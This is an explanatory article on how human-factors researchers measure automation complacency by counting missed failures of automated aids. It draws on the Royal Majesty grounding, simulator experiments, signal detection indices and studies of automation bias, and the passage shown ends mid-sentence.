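# Missed automation failures as a measure of automation complacency

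## What is automation complacency, and what is a missed failure?

Automation complacency is a term from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. It means checking an automated system less than one should, and performing worse as a result when the system fails. Safety writers have cited it in transport accidents and medical incidents, and by the early 1990s psychologists were studying it in the laboratory. They usually let an automated system fail and count a missed failure if the person using it doesn't respond correctly within the time allowed. Researchers often describe people who miss many failures as complacent. How well the count supports that description depends partly on what "complacency" and "missed failure" mean.

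### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left St. George's, Bermuda, for Boston around noon on June 9, 1995, with 1,509 people aboard. At about 22:25 the next evening it ran onto Rose and Crown Shoal, ten miles east of Nantucket Island and about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

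About 52 minutes into the voyage, the GPS antenna cable had pulled far enough out of its connection to cut the receiver off from the satellites. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, estimating its position from the last known position and the ship's speed and heading, with no correction for wind or current. With the wind from the east-north-east, the ship drifted slowly west-south-west while the receiver kept giving positions along the planned track. The receiver flagged its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read the flag, so it steered by the false positions.

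To catch bad GPS data, the autopilot calculated the ship's position by dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if the GPS position differed from the result by more than 200 metres. But once the GPS receiver was also dead reckoning, from the same compass and speed log, the two positions agreed almost exactly and the alarm did not sound. The only remaining warnings were a series of chirps lasting one second in total and the letters SOL and DR on a three-inch-high display in the chart room, behind the officers' console. The watch officers knew what the letters meant, but all of them testified that they had not seen them.

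The officers plotted the ship's position on the chart every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the same GPS that the autopilot used, so the plots could only agree with the autopilot. The bridge also had a Loran-C receiver, which finds a position from land-based radio stations, and it showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The officers gave different accounts of how they used it. The second officer said that it was not his practice to verify the GPS against the Loran-C. The navigator said that he looked at the Loran-C frequently. The chief officer said that he had compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 on the last day and found them about a mile apart, but this is hard to reconcile with the ship's position, which was by then well to the west of its track. The NTSB concluded that nobody was making deliberate cross-checks.

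The officers missed other signs in the last few hours. The chief officer assumed a radar target was the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes and didn't confirm it by eye. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had. Lookouts reported high red lights to port and later blue and white water dead ahead, but the second officer didn't act on either report. By then the ship had been on the wrong course for more than 34 hours.

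In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB cited the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge system, the cruise line's failure to train the officers, defects in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's inaction. The NTSB did not use the word "complacency" in the finding. Many people would have, and whether they would have been right depends on how the word is defined.

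### From a state of mind to a standard of checking

Automation researchers took the word "complacency" from aviation. In April 1976 NASA opened its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which let pilots, air traffic controllers and anyone else report hazards confidentially. In *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976) wrote that automation had brought human-factors problems "whose potential for causing serious system problems may not be fully understood."

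Later authors credit the reporting system with a definition of complacency, which they date to the same year, as self-satisfaction that can lead to a loss of vigilance and that rests on an unjustified assumption that the system is in a satisfactory state. (They usually cite page 23 of that first quarterly report, but the report's text stops at page 21 and contains no definition of complacency, so the wording probably comes from another document of the programme.) Self-satisfaction and assumption are states of mind, which an analyst has to guess at from a pilot's written account or a wrecked aircraft.

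The psychologist Earl Wiener questioned the word as early as 1981, in a paper for a corporate aviation seminar titled "Complacency: is the term useful for air safety?" Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article from a safety consultancy, cites the paper and lists concepts that writers have tied to the word, from boredom and contentment to workload, attention and trust in automation. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, relays critics' complaint that such explanations replace one big term with another instead of breaking it into smaller parts, and so give an illusion of understanding what causes a risk.

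Pilots still use the word "complacency", often for errors that don't involve automation. The ASRS newsletter describes a light-aircraft pilot who overlooked part of a checklist, lost engine power while approaching to land, and blamed complacency.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey narrowed the definition of complacency in a 2010 review, and most later work on automation starts from their version. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) restates it as three conditions: a human operator is monitoring an automated system, the operator monitors it less often than is optimal or than some norm requires, and performance fails as a result. The definition no longer includes self-satisfaction, and it relies on behaviour that an observer could in principle measure against a standard.

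The standard carries a lot of the weight, as the *Royal Majesty* shows. A company circular told watch officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes. The master asked for an hourly plot. Neither instruction required anyone to compare the GPS with the Loran-C. Against the master's rule the officers did enough checking, and against the circular they may have done too little. Against the traditional seamanship to which the NTSB held them, which calls for at least two independent sources of position, all those hourly fixes barely counted as checking, since each of them repeated what the GPS had already put on the screen. So "less than they should" has no meaning until someone says how much checking, and of what kind, a good operator would do. (Some researchers add that when a system is very reliable a good operator might sensibly look at it rather seldom.)

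The 2010 definition also has a problem because it requires performance to fail. If the antenna cable had held, the same officers plotting the same fixes would have reached Boston on time, and the definition would not have classed them as complacent. Some researchers have gone further and argued that complacency can only be inferred after an error has occurred. Merritt and colleagues find this somewhat circular, because the outcome that complacency is supposed to explain becomes part of its definition. They describe an alternative, which is to compare how often a person monitors with how often they ideally would, whether or not anything goes wrong.

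### Aids, errors and trust

A decision aid is an automated system that alerts a person to a situation or recommends what to do about it. The *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot also steered the ship, but its position alarm and map display were decision aids in this sense. In an automation failure, the aid either gives no output when it should or gives a wrong one. The ship had both kinds of failure at once, because the alarm never sounded and the map wrongly showed the ship in the traffic lanes.

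The time limit matters to the definition of a missed failure. Just after the ship struck the shoal, the master had the GPS checked against the Loran-C and saw a difference of at least 15 miles. The crew had correctly found that the GPS was in error, but some minutes too late to be of use. The deadline in this case was the moment the ship struck, whereas in an experiment the researcher sets it.

Researchers sort the errors that follow an automation failure by what the user does. A person who fails to act because the aid gave no alert makes an omission error. The officers made one for 34 hours, on a bridge where earlier GPS trouble had usually set off the loud alarm. A person who follows an aid's wrong advice makes a commission error. For example, the second officer told the master that he had seen a buoy when he had not, and explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Merritt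 and colleagues describe an omission error differently, as a failure to act on an accurate signal. That would include ignoring a working alarm, which is a different mistake from waiting for an alarm that never comes.

Automation bias is using an aid's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. The NTSB drew on research on this bias by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka to explain why the officers preferred the map to the evidence outside the window. The agency said they were "sailing the map display". Automation bias overlaps with complacency, and the same missed failure can be an instance of both. The terms differ in emphasis, since complacency concerns how much a person checks and automation bias concerns what they use in place of their own judgment when deciding.

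The argument over missed failures depends on distinguishing trust from reliance, which are easily confused. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to expect that the aid will do its job when one cannot be certain of it. Reliance is a behaviour, either acting on the aid's output or leaving a task to it. Researchers can observe reliance directly, but they have to ask people about their trust or infer it.

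A pilot's letter that Billings and colleagues printed in full touches on both trust and reliance. The letter concerned the ground proximity warning system, which sounds a command to pull up when the aircraft seems too close to the ground or is sinking too fast. On trust, the pilot wrote that a few malfunctions were enough to create "a very real doubt" about the system's reliability. On reliance, the pilot wrote that crews did not pull up at once when the command sounded, in part because so many different conditions could set it off. A crew might trust the system and still wait to find out which condition had triggered it.

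Complacency in the 2010 sense is neither of these, though Merritt and colleagues expect that, other things being equal, people who trust a system more are more likely to become complacent about it.

### Missed failures and unrecorded failures

A missed failure is also called an unobserved failure, which can mean either that the user did not notice it or that neither the user nor anyone evaluating the work identified it. The second kind is better called an unrecorded failure. The measure of complacency counts failures that the user missed, and unrecorded failures make this difficult because nobody knows to count them.

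Until the evening of June 10, the *Royal Majesty*'s GPS failure was missed and also unrecorded, in the sense that no one had identified it as a failure. The bell log, a device at the back of the bridge that took its course and speed from the GPS, had been printing evidence of it since about 13:11 the previous day. The printed headings alternated between 197° and 000° while the ship held a course of about 336°, but no one read them as a sign of trouble until after the ship ran aground. Investigators then came aboard and recorded the failure as one that the crew had missed. With less wind to push it off its track, the ship might have reached Boston harbour without anyone noticing the same fault.

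Voluntary reporting systems can't capture failures that users miss, because those users have nothing to report. ASRS received 1,464 reports in its first three months, all from people who had seen or been involved in something they thought dangerous. One of those early reports described a failure that was hard to notice. On May 16, 1976, the radar data processing at the Miami air traffic control centre failed for five minutes, and so did the warning that should have told controllers their displays had frozen. Billings and colleagues write that the screens looked normal, but somebody worked out what had happened and reported it. The files don't show how many similar freezes went unreported.

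An experimenter avoids this difficulty by planting the failures. The experimenter then knows when each one occurred and can count every one that the user misses.

### What the count assumes

Merritt and colleagues note that researchers have often treated complacency simply as a failure to detect an automation error, or as an unacceptably slow response to one. Inferring complacent trust from such results means assuming that the user trusts the aid and therefore monitors it less than the standard requires. It also means assuming that the user does not notice the failure because they are not looking or do not verify the output. The user therefore does not respond correctly, and the evaluator counts a miss.

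The count records only the end of this chain, where the aid failed and the user did not respond correctly in time. The evaluator must infer everything earlier, including that the user didn't notice the failure, because a user who sees a failure but responds wrongly or too late is counted the same as one who never saw it.

The NTSB had much more evidence than a count of missed failures. From the charts, the bell log and the officers' sworn testimony, it could say with some confidence what the officers had looked at and what they had overlooked. But on the first link, the officers' trust in the equipment, it wrote only that they "may have believed" that about three and a half years of reliable GPS had made a second source of position unnecessary.

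## How are missed failures counted when a person monitors an automated system?

The best-known count of missed failures comes from a computer flight simulation in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty participants each completed four 30-minute sessions. They manually kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks, while an automated aid monitored the engine gauges. The aid occasionally failed to detect a malfunction, and the researchers counted how often the participant caught it.

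### How the experiment worked

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a short report for the US Navy, described the method a year earlier. The researchers tested 24 people on the same simulation, and these may well be some of the 40.

The screen showed four gauges for temperature and pressure, and each pointer normally wobbled around the middle of its scale. In a malfunction, one pointer began to wobble around a higher or lower point. When the aid detected the malfunction, a red warning light came on and the computer corrected the gauge in four seconds, during which the participant's keys did nothing. When the aid failed, a green light marked "OK" stayed on. The pointer was the only sign of the malfunction, and the participant had to notice it and press the key for that gauge. A correct press returned the pointer to the middle at once and held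 it there for a second and a half. If the participant did nothing, the computer reset the gauge ten seconds after the malfunction began.

An automation failure was a malfunction that the aid did not respond to. The failure counted as detected if the participant pressed the correct key within ten seconds, and as missed otherwise. A key press in the eleventh second, when the pointer had already returned to the middle, was too late to count as a detection.

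Every ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions at unpredictable moments. For some participants the aid caught 14 of the 16 in every block, a reliability of 87.5%. For others it caught nine, or 56.25%. The remaining participants had an aid that alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. (Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, rounds the higher level to 88% and puts the lower one at 52%. Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, gives 56.25% for the 1993 experiment, which matches nine out of 16.)

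Participants first practised all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, and the researchers asked them to give each task equal attention. Before the main sessions, the researchers told them that the gauges were now automated and that they should concentrate on the joystick and the fuel. But they also told them that the aid was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

In the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues predicted that a steady aid would lead to more misses than a changeable one. They borrowed an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who called it premature cognitive commitment: a person forms an opinion of a device on first meeting it and, if the device always behaves in the same way, never reconsiders. (They also credited the old self-satisfaction definition to the coding manual of NASA's reporting system, which is probably the document that later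 authors meant to cite.)

### What the participants missed

As predicted, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that after about 20 minutes people caught far fewer failures when the aid's reliability was constant than when it varied. In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey put the average detection rates at 33% with constant reliability and 82% with variable reliability.

In the 1992 report, the two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in each of the eleven blocks that followed. The variable group's detection rate rose above 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the aid off to imitate a total breakdown, so participants had to detect all 16 malfunctions in each block themselves. The constant group then improved but did not reach the variable group's level.

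People with a constant aid did about equally badly whether the aid was good or poor, which surprised the researchers. Those with the good aid had two failures to catch every ten minutes and those with the poor one had seven, but the difference in their performance was not significant. The variable aid had an average reliability of about 72%, between the two constant levels, so the variable group cannot have done better simply because its aid was worse and needed more watching.

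Parasuraman and colleagues checked several other explanations in 1992. The two groups responded equally fast, so the constant group was not trading accuracy for speed. They had also performed about equally well by hand at the start. They did equally well on the joystick and fuel tasks, so the variable group was not neglecting those tasks to watch the gauges. This suggests that the constant group could have watched the gauges more closely without doing much worse on its other tasks.

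In the second 1993 experiment, participants only had to monitor the gauges. They caught nearly every failure, and it no longer mattered whether the aid's reliability was constant or variable. The shifted pointers were therefore easy enough to see, but people missed them when they had two other tasks at the same time.

### The miss rate and the manual baseline

The miss rate is the number of missed failures divided by the number of automation failures that the user could have caught. Suppose that 100 malfunctions occur and the aid catches 88 of them. That leaves 12 automation failures. If the user catches four of the 12, then:

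detection rate = 4 / 12 = 33%

miss rate = 8 / 12 = 67%

The miss rate excludes the 88 malfunctions that the aid dealt with, because the user had no chance to catch them. Dividing the eight misses by all 100 malfunctions would give 8%, which measures how often the person and the aid together let a malfunction through. That figure is also useful, but it would fall if the aid improved, even if the user still missed two out of three failures.

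A miss rate of 67% may only mean that the task is hard. To find out how much the aid has to do with it, a researcher needs a manual baseline, which is how often people catch the same malfunctions when they do the same work without the aid. The difference is usually called the complacency effect:

complacency effect = manual detection rate − detection rate with the aid

If people working by hand catch 75% of the malfunctions, the effect in the example is 75 − 33 = 42 percentage points. If the gauges are so hard to read that people catch only 40% by hand, the same eight misses give an effect of 7 points. The effect's name suggests a cause, but the subtraction shows only that people catch a smaller share of the malfunctions the aid misses than they would catch by hand. It also doesn't show that people should stop using the aid. In the first case, the person and the aid together catch 92 of 100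 malfunctions, while the person alone would catch 75.

A proper baseline removes the aid and keeps everything else the same, including the other tasks. The near-perfect detection in the second 1993 experiment is not such a baseline, because participants still had the aid but did not have the joystick and fuel-tank tasks. Subtracting the 33% detection rate from that figure would mix the effect of the aid with the effect of the other tasks.

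The 1992 report gives no percentage for the real baseline, the detection rate without an aid. It notes only that both groups had "similar, high detection rates under manual control". The constant group evidently fell well below its own manual level, but the size of the drop can't be calculated from that remark. The 49-point gap between the constant group's 33% and the variable group's 82% doesn't measure that drop, since both groups had an aid. If people catch about 80% of failures by hand, the variable group showed no complacency effect.

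The manual figures probably come from the practice period, when participants gave all three tasks equal attention. With the aid, they were told to concentrate on the other two tasks. Some of the drop from manual to aided detection may therefore have occurred because participants followed this instruction. This does not affect the comparison between constant and variable aids, because everyone heard the same instructions.

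### An earlier experiment that found almost no effect

*A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989) had a cleaner baseline. The researchers worked for the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, which was planning to give controllers more automated help. Forty students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours as 16 aircraft moved along two routes. The students had to spot any two aircraft on the same route at the same altitude, which meant repeatedly comparing the altitude labels.

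Half of the students had an aid that announced these pairs. It failed to announce two of the 24, one in the first half-hour and one near the end, so it was about 92% reliable. The other half watched the same traffic without an aid, so Thackray and Touchstone could compare the groups on the same events. They expected the students with the aid to miss more of them, especially late in the session.

Each group had 20 students, and each student faced two events, so each group had 40 chances to catch one. The students with the aid caught 35 (87.5%) and the students without it caught 36 (90%), so the complacency effect was 2.5 percentage points. Every student caught the first event, and all nine misses came in the last half-hour.

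The only clear difference was in speed at the start of the session. The students with the aid took 28.2 seconds on average to notice its first failure, compared with 14.1 seconds for the same event without the aid. By the last event, the averages were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, and the difference was no longer significant.

With only forty chances per group, the result is compatible with no effect or with an effect of about ten points, but an effect as large as the gap between the two 1993 groups would have been hard to miss. Thackray and Touchstone suggested that their students took the job seriously because they had been told that backing up the computer was an important part of it. Their two groups also rated their own effort and attention similarly. Thackray and Touchstone were cautious about applying the result to real control rooms, where failures would be much rarer, and thought that a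 definite answer might need long field studies.

Prinzel reports that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh attributed Thackray and Touchstone's null result to a short session and to the students having only one monitoring task. The first reason is odd, because the students watched for two hours and participants in the 1993 study were already missing failures after 20 minutes. The second is more convincing, because people in the 1993 study also caught nearly every failure when they had only the gauges to watch. The instructions may also have mattered. Thackray and Touchstone stressed the job of backing up the aid, while the later experimenters told people to concentrate on something else.

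### Other reliabilities and other people

Two levels of reliability are too few to settle whether people miss more failures with a more reliable aid. May, Molloy and Parasuraman tested a wider range in 1993 and reported that people caught fewer failures as the aid became more reliable. This fits the usual idea of complacency better than the finding of no difference between 87.5% and 56.25% reliability.

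People may also have missed failures because they were looking at the joystick task and the gauges sat away from it. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman tested this in 1997 by moving the gauges to the centre of the screen. According to Prinzel, they compared an aid with a constant reliability of 87.5% to one whose reliability varied, and people still monitored the constant aid poorly. Eye-tracking would be needed to tell whether people were looking at the gauges and failing to see them.

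Most of these participants were not pilots. Singh and colleagues studied pilots in 1998, and Galster and Parasuraman studied instrument-rated general-aviation pilots in 2001, with countermeasures in mind. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that complacency affects both experts and beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. The evidence is less independent than the number of studies suggests, because Parasuraman was an author of the review and of every study except Thackray and Touchstone's.

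### Late responses and silent users

The time limit for responding can create a complacency effect or hide one. Thackray and Touchstone allowed 90 seconds, and the gauge experiment allowed ten. Every student in the radar task caught the first failure. Those without the aid took about 14 seconds, with little variation, while some of those with the aid were very slow. With a 30-second limit, most of the unaided students would still have succeeded but some of the aided ones would have failed, so the same responses would have shown a complacency effect.

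Because the experimenter chooses the time limit for responding, readers need to know what it was. Publishing the response times also helps, but they leave out responses made after the limit. In 1992, Parasuraman and colleagues found that their two groups responded equally fast, but they could compare only responses made within ten seconds. A participant who always took 12 seconds would have been counted as missing every failure.

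People who notice a failure but do nothing about it are harder to count. In *Under pressure*, Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023) had drivers work on a word-search puzzle while a simulated car drove itself along a motorway. On one trip, the car overtook another vehicle without showing its turn signals. On another, a ransom demand with the driver's name at the top appeared on the touchscreen. The drivers could take control at any time, but they received no prompt to do so.

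Six of the 32 drivers with usable recordings took over after the turn signals failed, and nine of 33 did so after the ransom demand. An evaluator who counted taking over as the correct response would record that 24 drivers missed the ransom demand, which addressed them by name and asked for £200. It is much more likely that most of them saw it, noticed that the car was driving normally, and left it alone. The turn signal failure is harder to interpret, because a driver who did nothing might have been looking at the puzzle or thought the fault harmless. Payre and colleagues treated taking over as a sign of distrust and did not count misses.

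Asking people what they noticed measures awareness more directly than counting key presses, but it depends on memory. Parasuraman and colleagues used this method in another experiment in the 1992 report. They planted small irregularities, such as a slow drift of the joystick target, in whichever task was automated. Participants later reported half of the irregularities in the joystick task, 40% of those in the gauges and 25% of those in the fuel system. The researchers did not ask after every block because the questions themselves teach people to look out for irregularities.

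### Why false interventions count too

A participant who pressed all four keys every few seconds would have a miss rate of zero without looking at the gauges. To tell this person from an attentive one, a researcher also has to count false interventions, which are responses made when nothing has gone wrong. In a cockpit, these can be as serious as a miss, for instance if a pilot shuts down a healthy engine.

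Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well people can tell a signal from its absence and how readily they respond. The theory starts from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the detection rate. The false-intervention rate, F, is the share of occasions without a failure on which the user steps in anyway. A function called z turns each rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Two quantities follow:

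d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 [z(H) + z(F)]

The first, d′, measures sensitivity. It is zero for someone who responds equally often whether or not there is a failure, and it rises as the person gets better at telling failures from normal operation. The second, c, measures willingness to respond. It is high for someone who responds only on strong evidence and negative for someone who responds readily.

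The two users in this table are invented. Their hit rates are the averages for the constant and variable groups in the 1993 study, but their false-intervention rates are made up.

| | H | F | Miss rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant user | 0.33 | 0.01 | 67% | 1.89 | 1.38 |
| Ready user | 0.82 | 0.20 | 18% | 1.76 | −0.04 |

The reluctant user misses almost four times as many failures as the ready user, but is very slightly better at telling a failure from normal operation. Judged by the miss rate alone, the reluctant user looks complacent. When false alarms are counted too, the main difference is that the ready user steps in on one in five occasions when nothing is wrong.

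The 1993 groups could have differed in their willingness to respond. The 1992 report gives no count of false interventions and does not list willingness to respond among the explanations it excludes. There is some indirect evidence against this explanation. People usually become more reluctant to respond when what they are looking for is rare. If reluctance caused the misses, those who had two failures to catch in ten minutes should have missed more than those who had seven, but the two subgroups did not differ significantly. Reluctance is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation, though a count of false interventions would have been better evidence.

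A count of false alarms is hard to turn into a rate, because a gauge runs continuously and there is no natural way to count the occasions when nothing went wrong. Suppose a participant presses a key wrongly ten times in a ten-minute block. If the researcher divides the block into 60 ten-second windows and sets aside the 16 that contain a malfunction, F is 10 out of 44, or 0.23. If the researcher divides the time separately for each of the four gauges, there are 224 windows without a malfunction and F is 0.045. With a hit rate of 0.82, the same performance gives a d′ of 1.66 by the first method and 2.61 by the second. Researchers can still compare groups within one experiment if they use the same method for everyone, but comparing d′ values from different monitoring studies is of little use.

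Small numbers cause trouble as well. With two failures in a block, a participant can only score 0, 50 or 100%, and z is infinite at both ends. Researchers can pool several blocks or nudge the extreme scores inwards. They can also use a different index. Prinzel lists one called A′ among his measures, which needs the same two rates but not the normal curve. When H is at least as large as F, the usual formula is:

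A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

An A′ of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination. Of the two invented users, the ready one has a slightly higher A′ (0.88 against 0.82), whereas d′ was higher for the reluctant one. This disagreement is a reason not to draw conclusions from small differences in either index. On both indices, the users are much closer in sensitivity than their miss rates suggest.

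Even when measured well, the two rates can't distinguish a person who checks too little from one who waits too long to respond. The reluctant user in the table might watch the gauges constantly, suspect many of the failures, and wait for more evidence until the ten seconds run out. Or the same user might look at the gauges so rarely that two failures in three go unseen, but respond correctly to every failure they see. Both habits can produce an H of 0.33 and an F of 0.01, and therefore the same d′ and c, but only the second involves checking too little.

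## How are missed failures counted when an aid gives advice?

The aid in the gauge experiment could fail only by staying silent when a pointer shifted. An aid that also tells people what to do can fail by giving wrong advice, such as telling a pilot to shut down a healthy engine. Silence can lead to omission errors and wrong advice to commission errors, and both count as missed failures.

Catching the two kinds of failure takes different work. Silence gives users no cue, so they have to be watching the instruments anyway. Wrong advice arrives at a definite moment and concerns a definite thing, so they only have to compare it with the instruments before acting. Researchers therefore divide each kind of error by its own number of opportunities:

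omission rate = silent failures the user did not respond to / all silent failures

commission rate = wrong recommendations the user followed / all wrong recommendations

### Six silent failures and six wrong recommendations

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, counted both kinds of error in a simulated flight task. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives fuller figures for what is evidently the same experiment.

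Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a coloured marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if the student didn't respond. Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended which button to press. The researchers told them that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong recommendation for six.

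On average, students with the aid failed to respond to 2.44 of the six silent failures, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six events, or 3%, so the complacency effect was about 38 percentage points. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, or 65%. One of the 39 students in this analysis followed none of them, and nine followed all six.

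Skitka gives no manual baseline for the wrong recommendations, because students without the aid had no recommendations to follow. Her totals still allow an estimate of how often those students got the same events wrong. On average, they responded correctly to 83.68 of the 100 events. They got 71.85 of the 88 ordinary events right and responded to 5.82 of the six on which the other group's aid was silent. That leaves about six correct responses for the six events with wrong recommendations, so they made almost no mistakes on them.

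A single miss rate for both kinds of failure would depend on how many of each the researchers planted. Students with the aid missed 6.36 of the 12 failures, or 53%. If they had missed each kind at the same rate, they would have missed 45% with ten silent failures and two wrong recommendations, and 61% with two silent failures and ten wrong recommendations.

The scoring matters too. Skitka counted any button press after a silent failure, even a wrong one, as evidence that the student had noticed the event. If a wrong press counted as a miss, as it did in the gauge experiment, the omission rate could only be 41% or higher. (Elsewhere in the report she puts the accuracy of students with the aid on these six events at 65%, but an average of 2.44 misses implies 59%.)

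Skitka and colleagues write in the abstract of their 1999 paper that people without the aid outperformed people with it. That was true only of the 12 failures. Over all 100 events, the students with the aid gave somewhat more correct responses (88.67 against 83.68), because they got 94% of the 88 ordinary events right, compared with 82% for the students without it.

In a second experiment in the NASA report, 144 students used the same kind of aid, some alone and some in pairs. They missed 31% of the silent failures and followed 54% of the wrong recommendations. Skitka taught one group about both errors and how to avoid them. That group followed 2.59 of the six wrong recommendations on average, compared with 3.84 in the group with ordinary instructions, but the training had no effect on omission errors. A researcher who added the two errors together might have concluded that the training helped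 people catch failures in general. (A second crew member made no difference to either error, and nor did the word "Verify" next to each recommendation.)

### Pilots and mammogram readers

These students had little training and nothing at stake. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had reported a similar study of professional pilots who flew airliners with computerised cockpits. In the simulator, the pilots missed 55% of the failures that the automation did not announce. When a false engine-fire warning came on, every pilot shut down the engine.

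Some of the pilots later remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had not shown. An investigator relying on interviews might therefore have concluded that these pilots had checked the warning against their instruments and confirmed it. Interviews are a poor way to learn what people noticed if the aid's advice changes what they remember seeing.

The 100% commission rate comes from one unusual kind of warning, an engine fire warning. A pilot may think it safer to shut down a healthy engine than to keep a burning one running, so the same pilots might well have questioned a wrong recommendation to change radio frequency.

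The pilots' 55% omission rate has no manual baseline, but a 2004 study of mammograms by Alberdi and colleagues includes one. The aid marked places on breast X-rays that might be cancer, and the researchers looked at cancers it had left unmarked. People reading the X-rays without the aid detected 46% of these cancers, and those reading with it detected 21%.

| Who was tested | Omission rate with the aid | Omission rate without it | Complacency effect |
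|---|---|---|---|
| Students in a simulated flight | 41% | 3% | 38 points |
| Airline pilots | 55% | no comparable figure | unknown |
| Mammogram readers | 79% | 54% | 25 points |

The mammogram readers have the highest omission rate in the table, but their complacency effect is smaller than the students' because readers without the aid also missed more than half of these cancers.

The baseline also has to come from the same cases, because cancers that a computer fails to mark are likely to be harder than average for people to detect too. If Alberdi and colleagues had compared the 21% with how often readers detect cancers of all kinds, the aid would probably have seemed more harmful than it was.

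People can also treat an aid's silence as advice. A mammogram reader may see a faint shape, notice that the aid has not marked it, and decide that it is harmless. If the shape is a cancer, the reader has made an omission error despite looking in the right place. Some aids display a message such as "No target" when they find nothing. If this message appears over a bag with a knife in it, one evaluator might call it a silent failure and another might call it wrong advice. They would then get different omission and commission rates from the same responses, so evaluators should decide how to classify such messages before counting errors.

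### Missing and wrong advice at the first failure

In Skitka's experiment, students were more likely to miss a failure when the aid gave wrong advice than when it stayed silent. But the aid failed 12 times, and the students knew from the start that it could. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) point out that in earlier comparisons, people had also expected the two kinds of failure to different degrees. They therefore compared the two at the first failure, after the aid had worked perfectly for several trials.

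Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated industrial process. An aid gave two groups perfect advice at first, then gave one group no advice and the other wrong advice. A third group worked without an aid throughout. While the aid was correct, it made people faster and more accurate and reduced their workload. Both failures reversed these gains, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. People who stopped receiving advice took longer to reach a diagnosis, and their accuracy fell only modestly.

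This agrees with the difference between 41% and 65% in Skitka's experiment and makes expectation a less likely explanation for that difference. But the missing advice was probably easier to notice than the silent failures in the flight task. A person who has a fault to diagnose and is used to getting advice can see that none has come, whereas when a flight aid doesn't announce a gauge in the red zone, its display looks the same as when nothing is wrong. The small loss of accuracy that Wickens and colleagues found is therefore a poor guide to how many failures people miss when they don't know there is anything to respond to.

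### Why agreement with an aid is not a count of missed failures

Many studies of advice report how often people agree with the aid. These figures look like commission and omission rates but include all the cases in which the aid was right. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, used two such measures:

compliance = alerts after which the user reports a target / all alerts

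reliance = "no target" messages after which the user reports no target / all "no target" messages

(Reliance here has a narrower meaning than usual, since it covers only the occasions when the aid reports nothing.)

Two people can have the same compliance even if they handle wrong advice in opposite ways. Suppose an aid gives 100 alerts and 75 are correct. One screener agrees with all 75 correct alerts and rejects the 25 false ones. Another agrees with 50 of the correct alerts and all 25 false ones. Both have a compliance of 75%, but the commission rate is zero for the first screener and 100% for the second.

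Chavaillaz and colleagues asked certified airport screeners and students to look for guns and knives in 265 X-ray images of bags. Half of each group could use an aid that was 75% reliable. Among those who used it, the screeners complied with 76% of its alerts and the students with 58%. The researchers noted that the screeners' figure was close to the reliability of the alerts, and suggested that experienced screeners were better at judging how reliable the aid was. That may be so, but a screener who agreed with three in four alerts at random would also score 75%.

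Compliance is even harder to interpret for some of the aid's failures, where the bag did contain a weapon but the aid pointed to a harmless object. A screener who rejected the bag agreed with a wrong cue but was right about the bag. This response counts toward compliance the same as rejecting a harmless bag because of a false alarm.

The screeners accepted 96% of the aid's "no target" messages and the students accepted 88%; these are their reliance scores. The aid never missed a weapon, so every one of those messages was correct and a perfect screener would have scored 100%. The screeners' higher score therefore doesn't show that they were more complacent. The students reported weapons in about 12% of the bags that the aid had rightly cleared. Because the aid had no silent failures, neither score shows how often participants would have missed one. Chavaillaz and colleagues recommend studying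 what people do when such an aid misses a weapon.

### Counting the correct answers that people abandon

An evaluator who counts only the cases where the aid was wrong still has a problem. Someone who agrees with wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone. To exclude such cases, researchers can ask for an answer before showing the advice and then see whether the person changes it. In a 2012 review of automation bias, Goddard and colleagues proposed counting the cases in which a person gives a correct answer, sees wrong advice and switches to the wrong answer. They called these negative consultations. The corresponding rate is:

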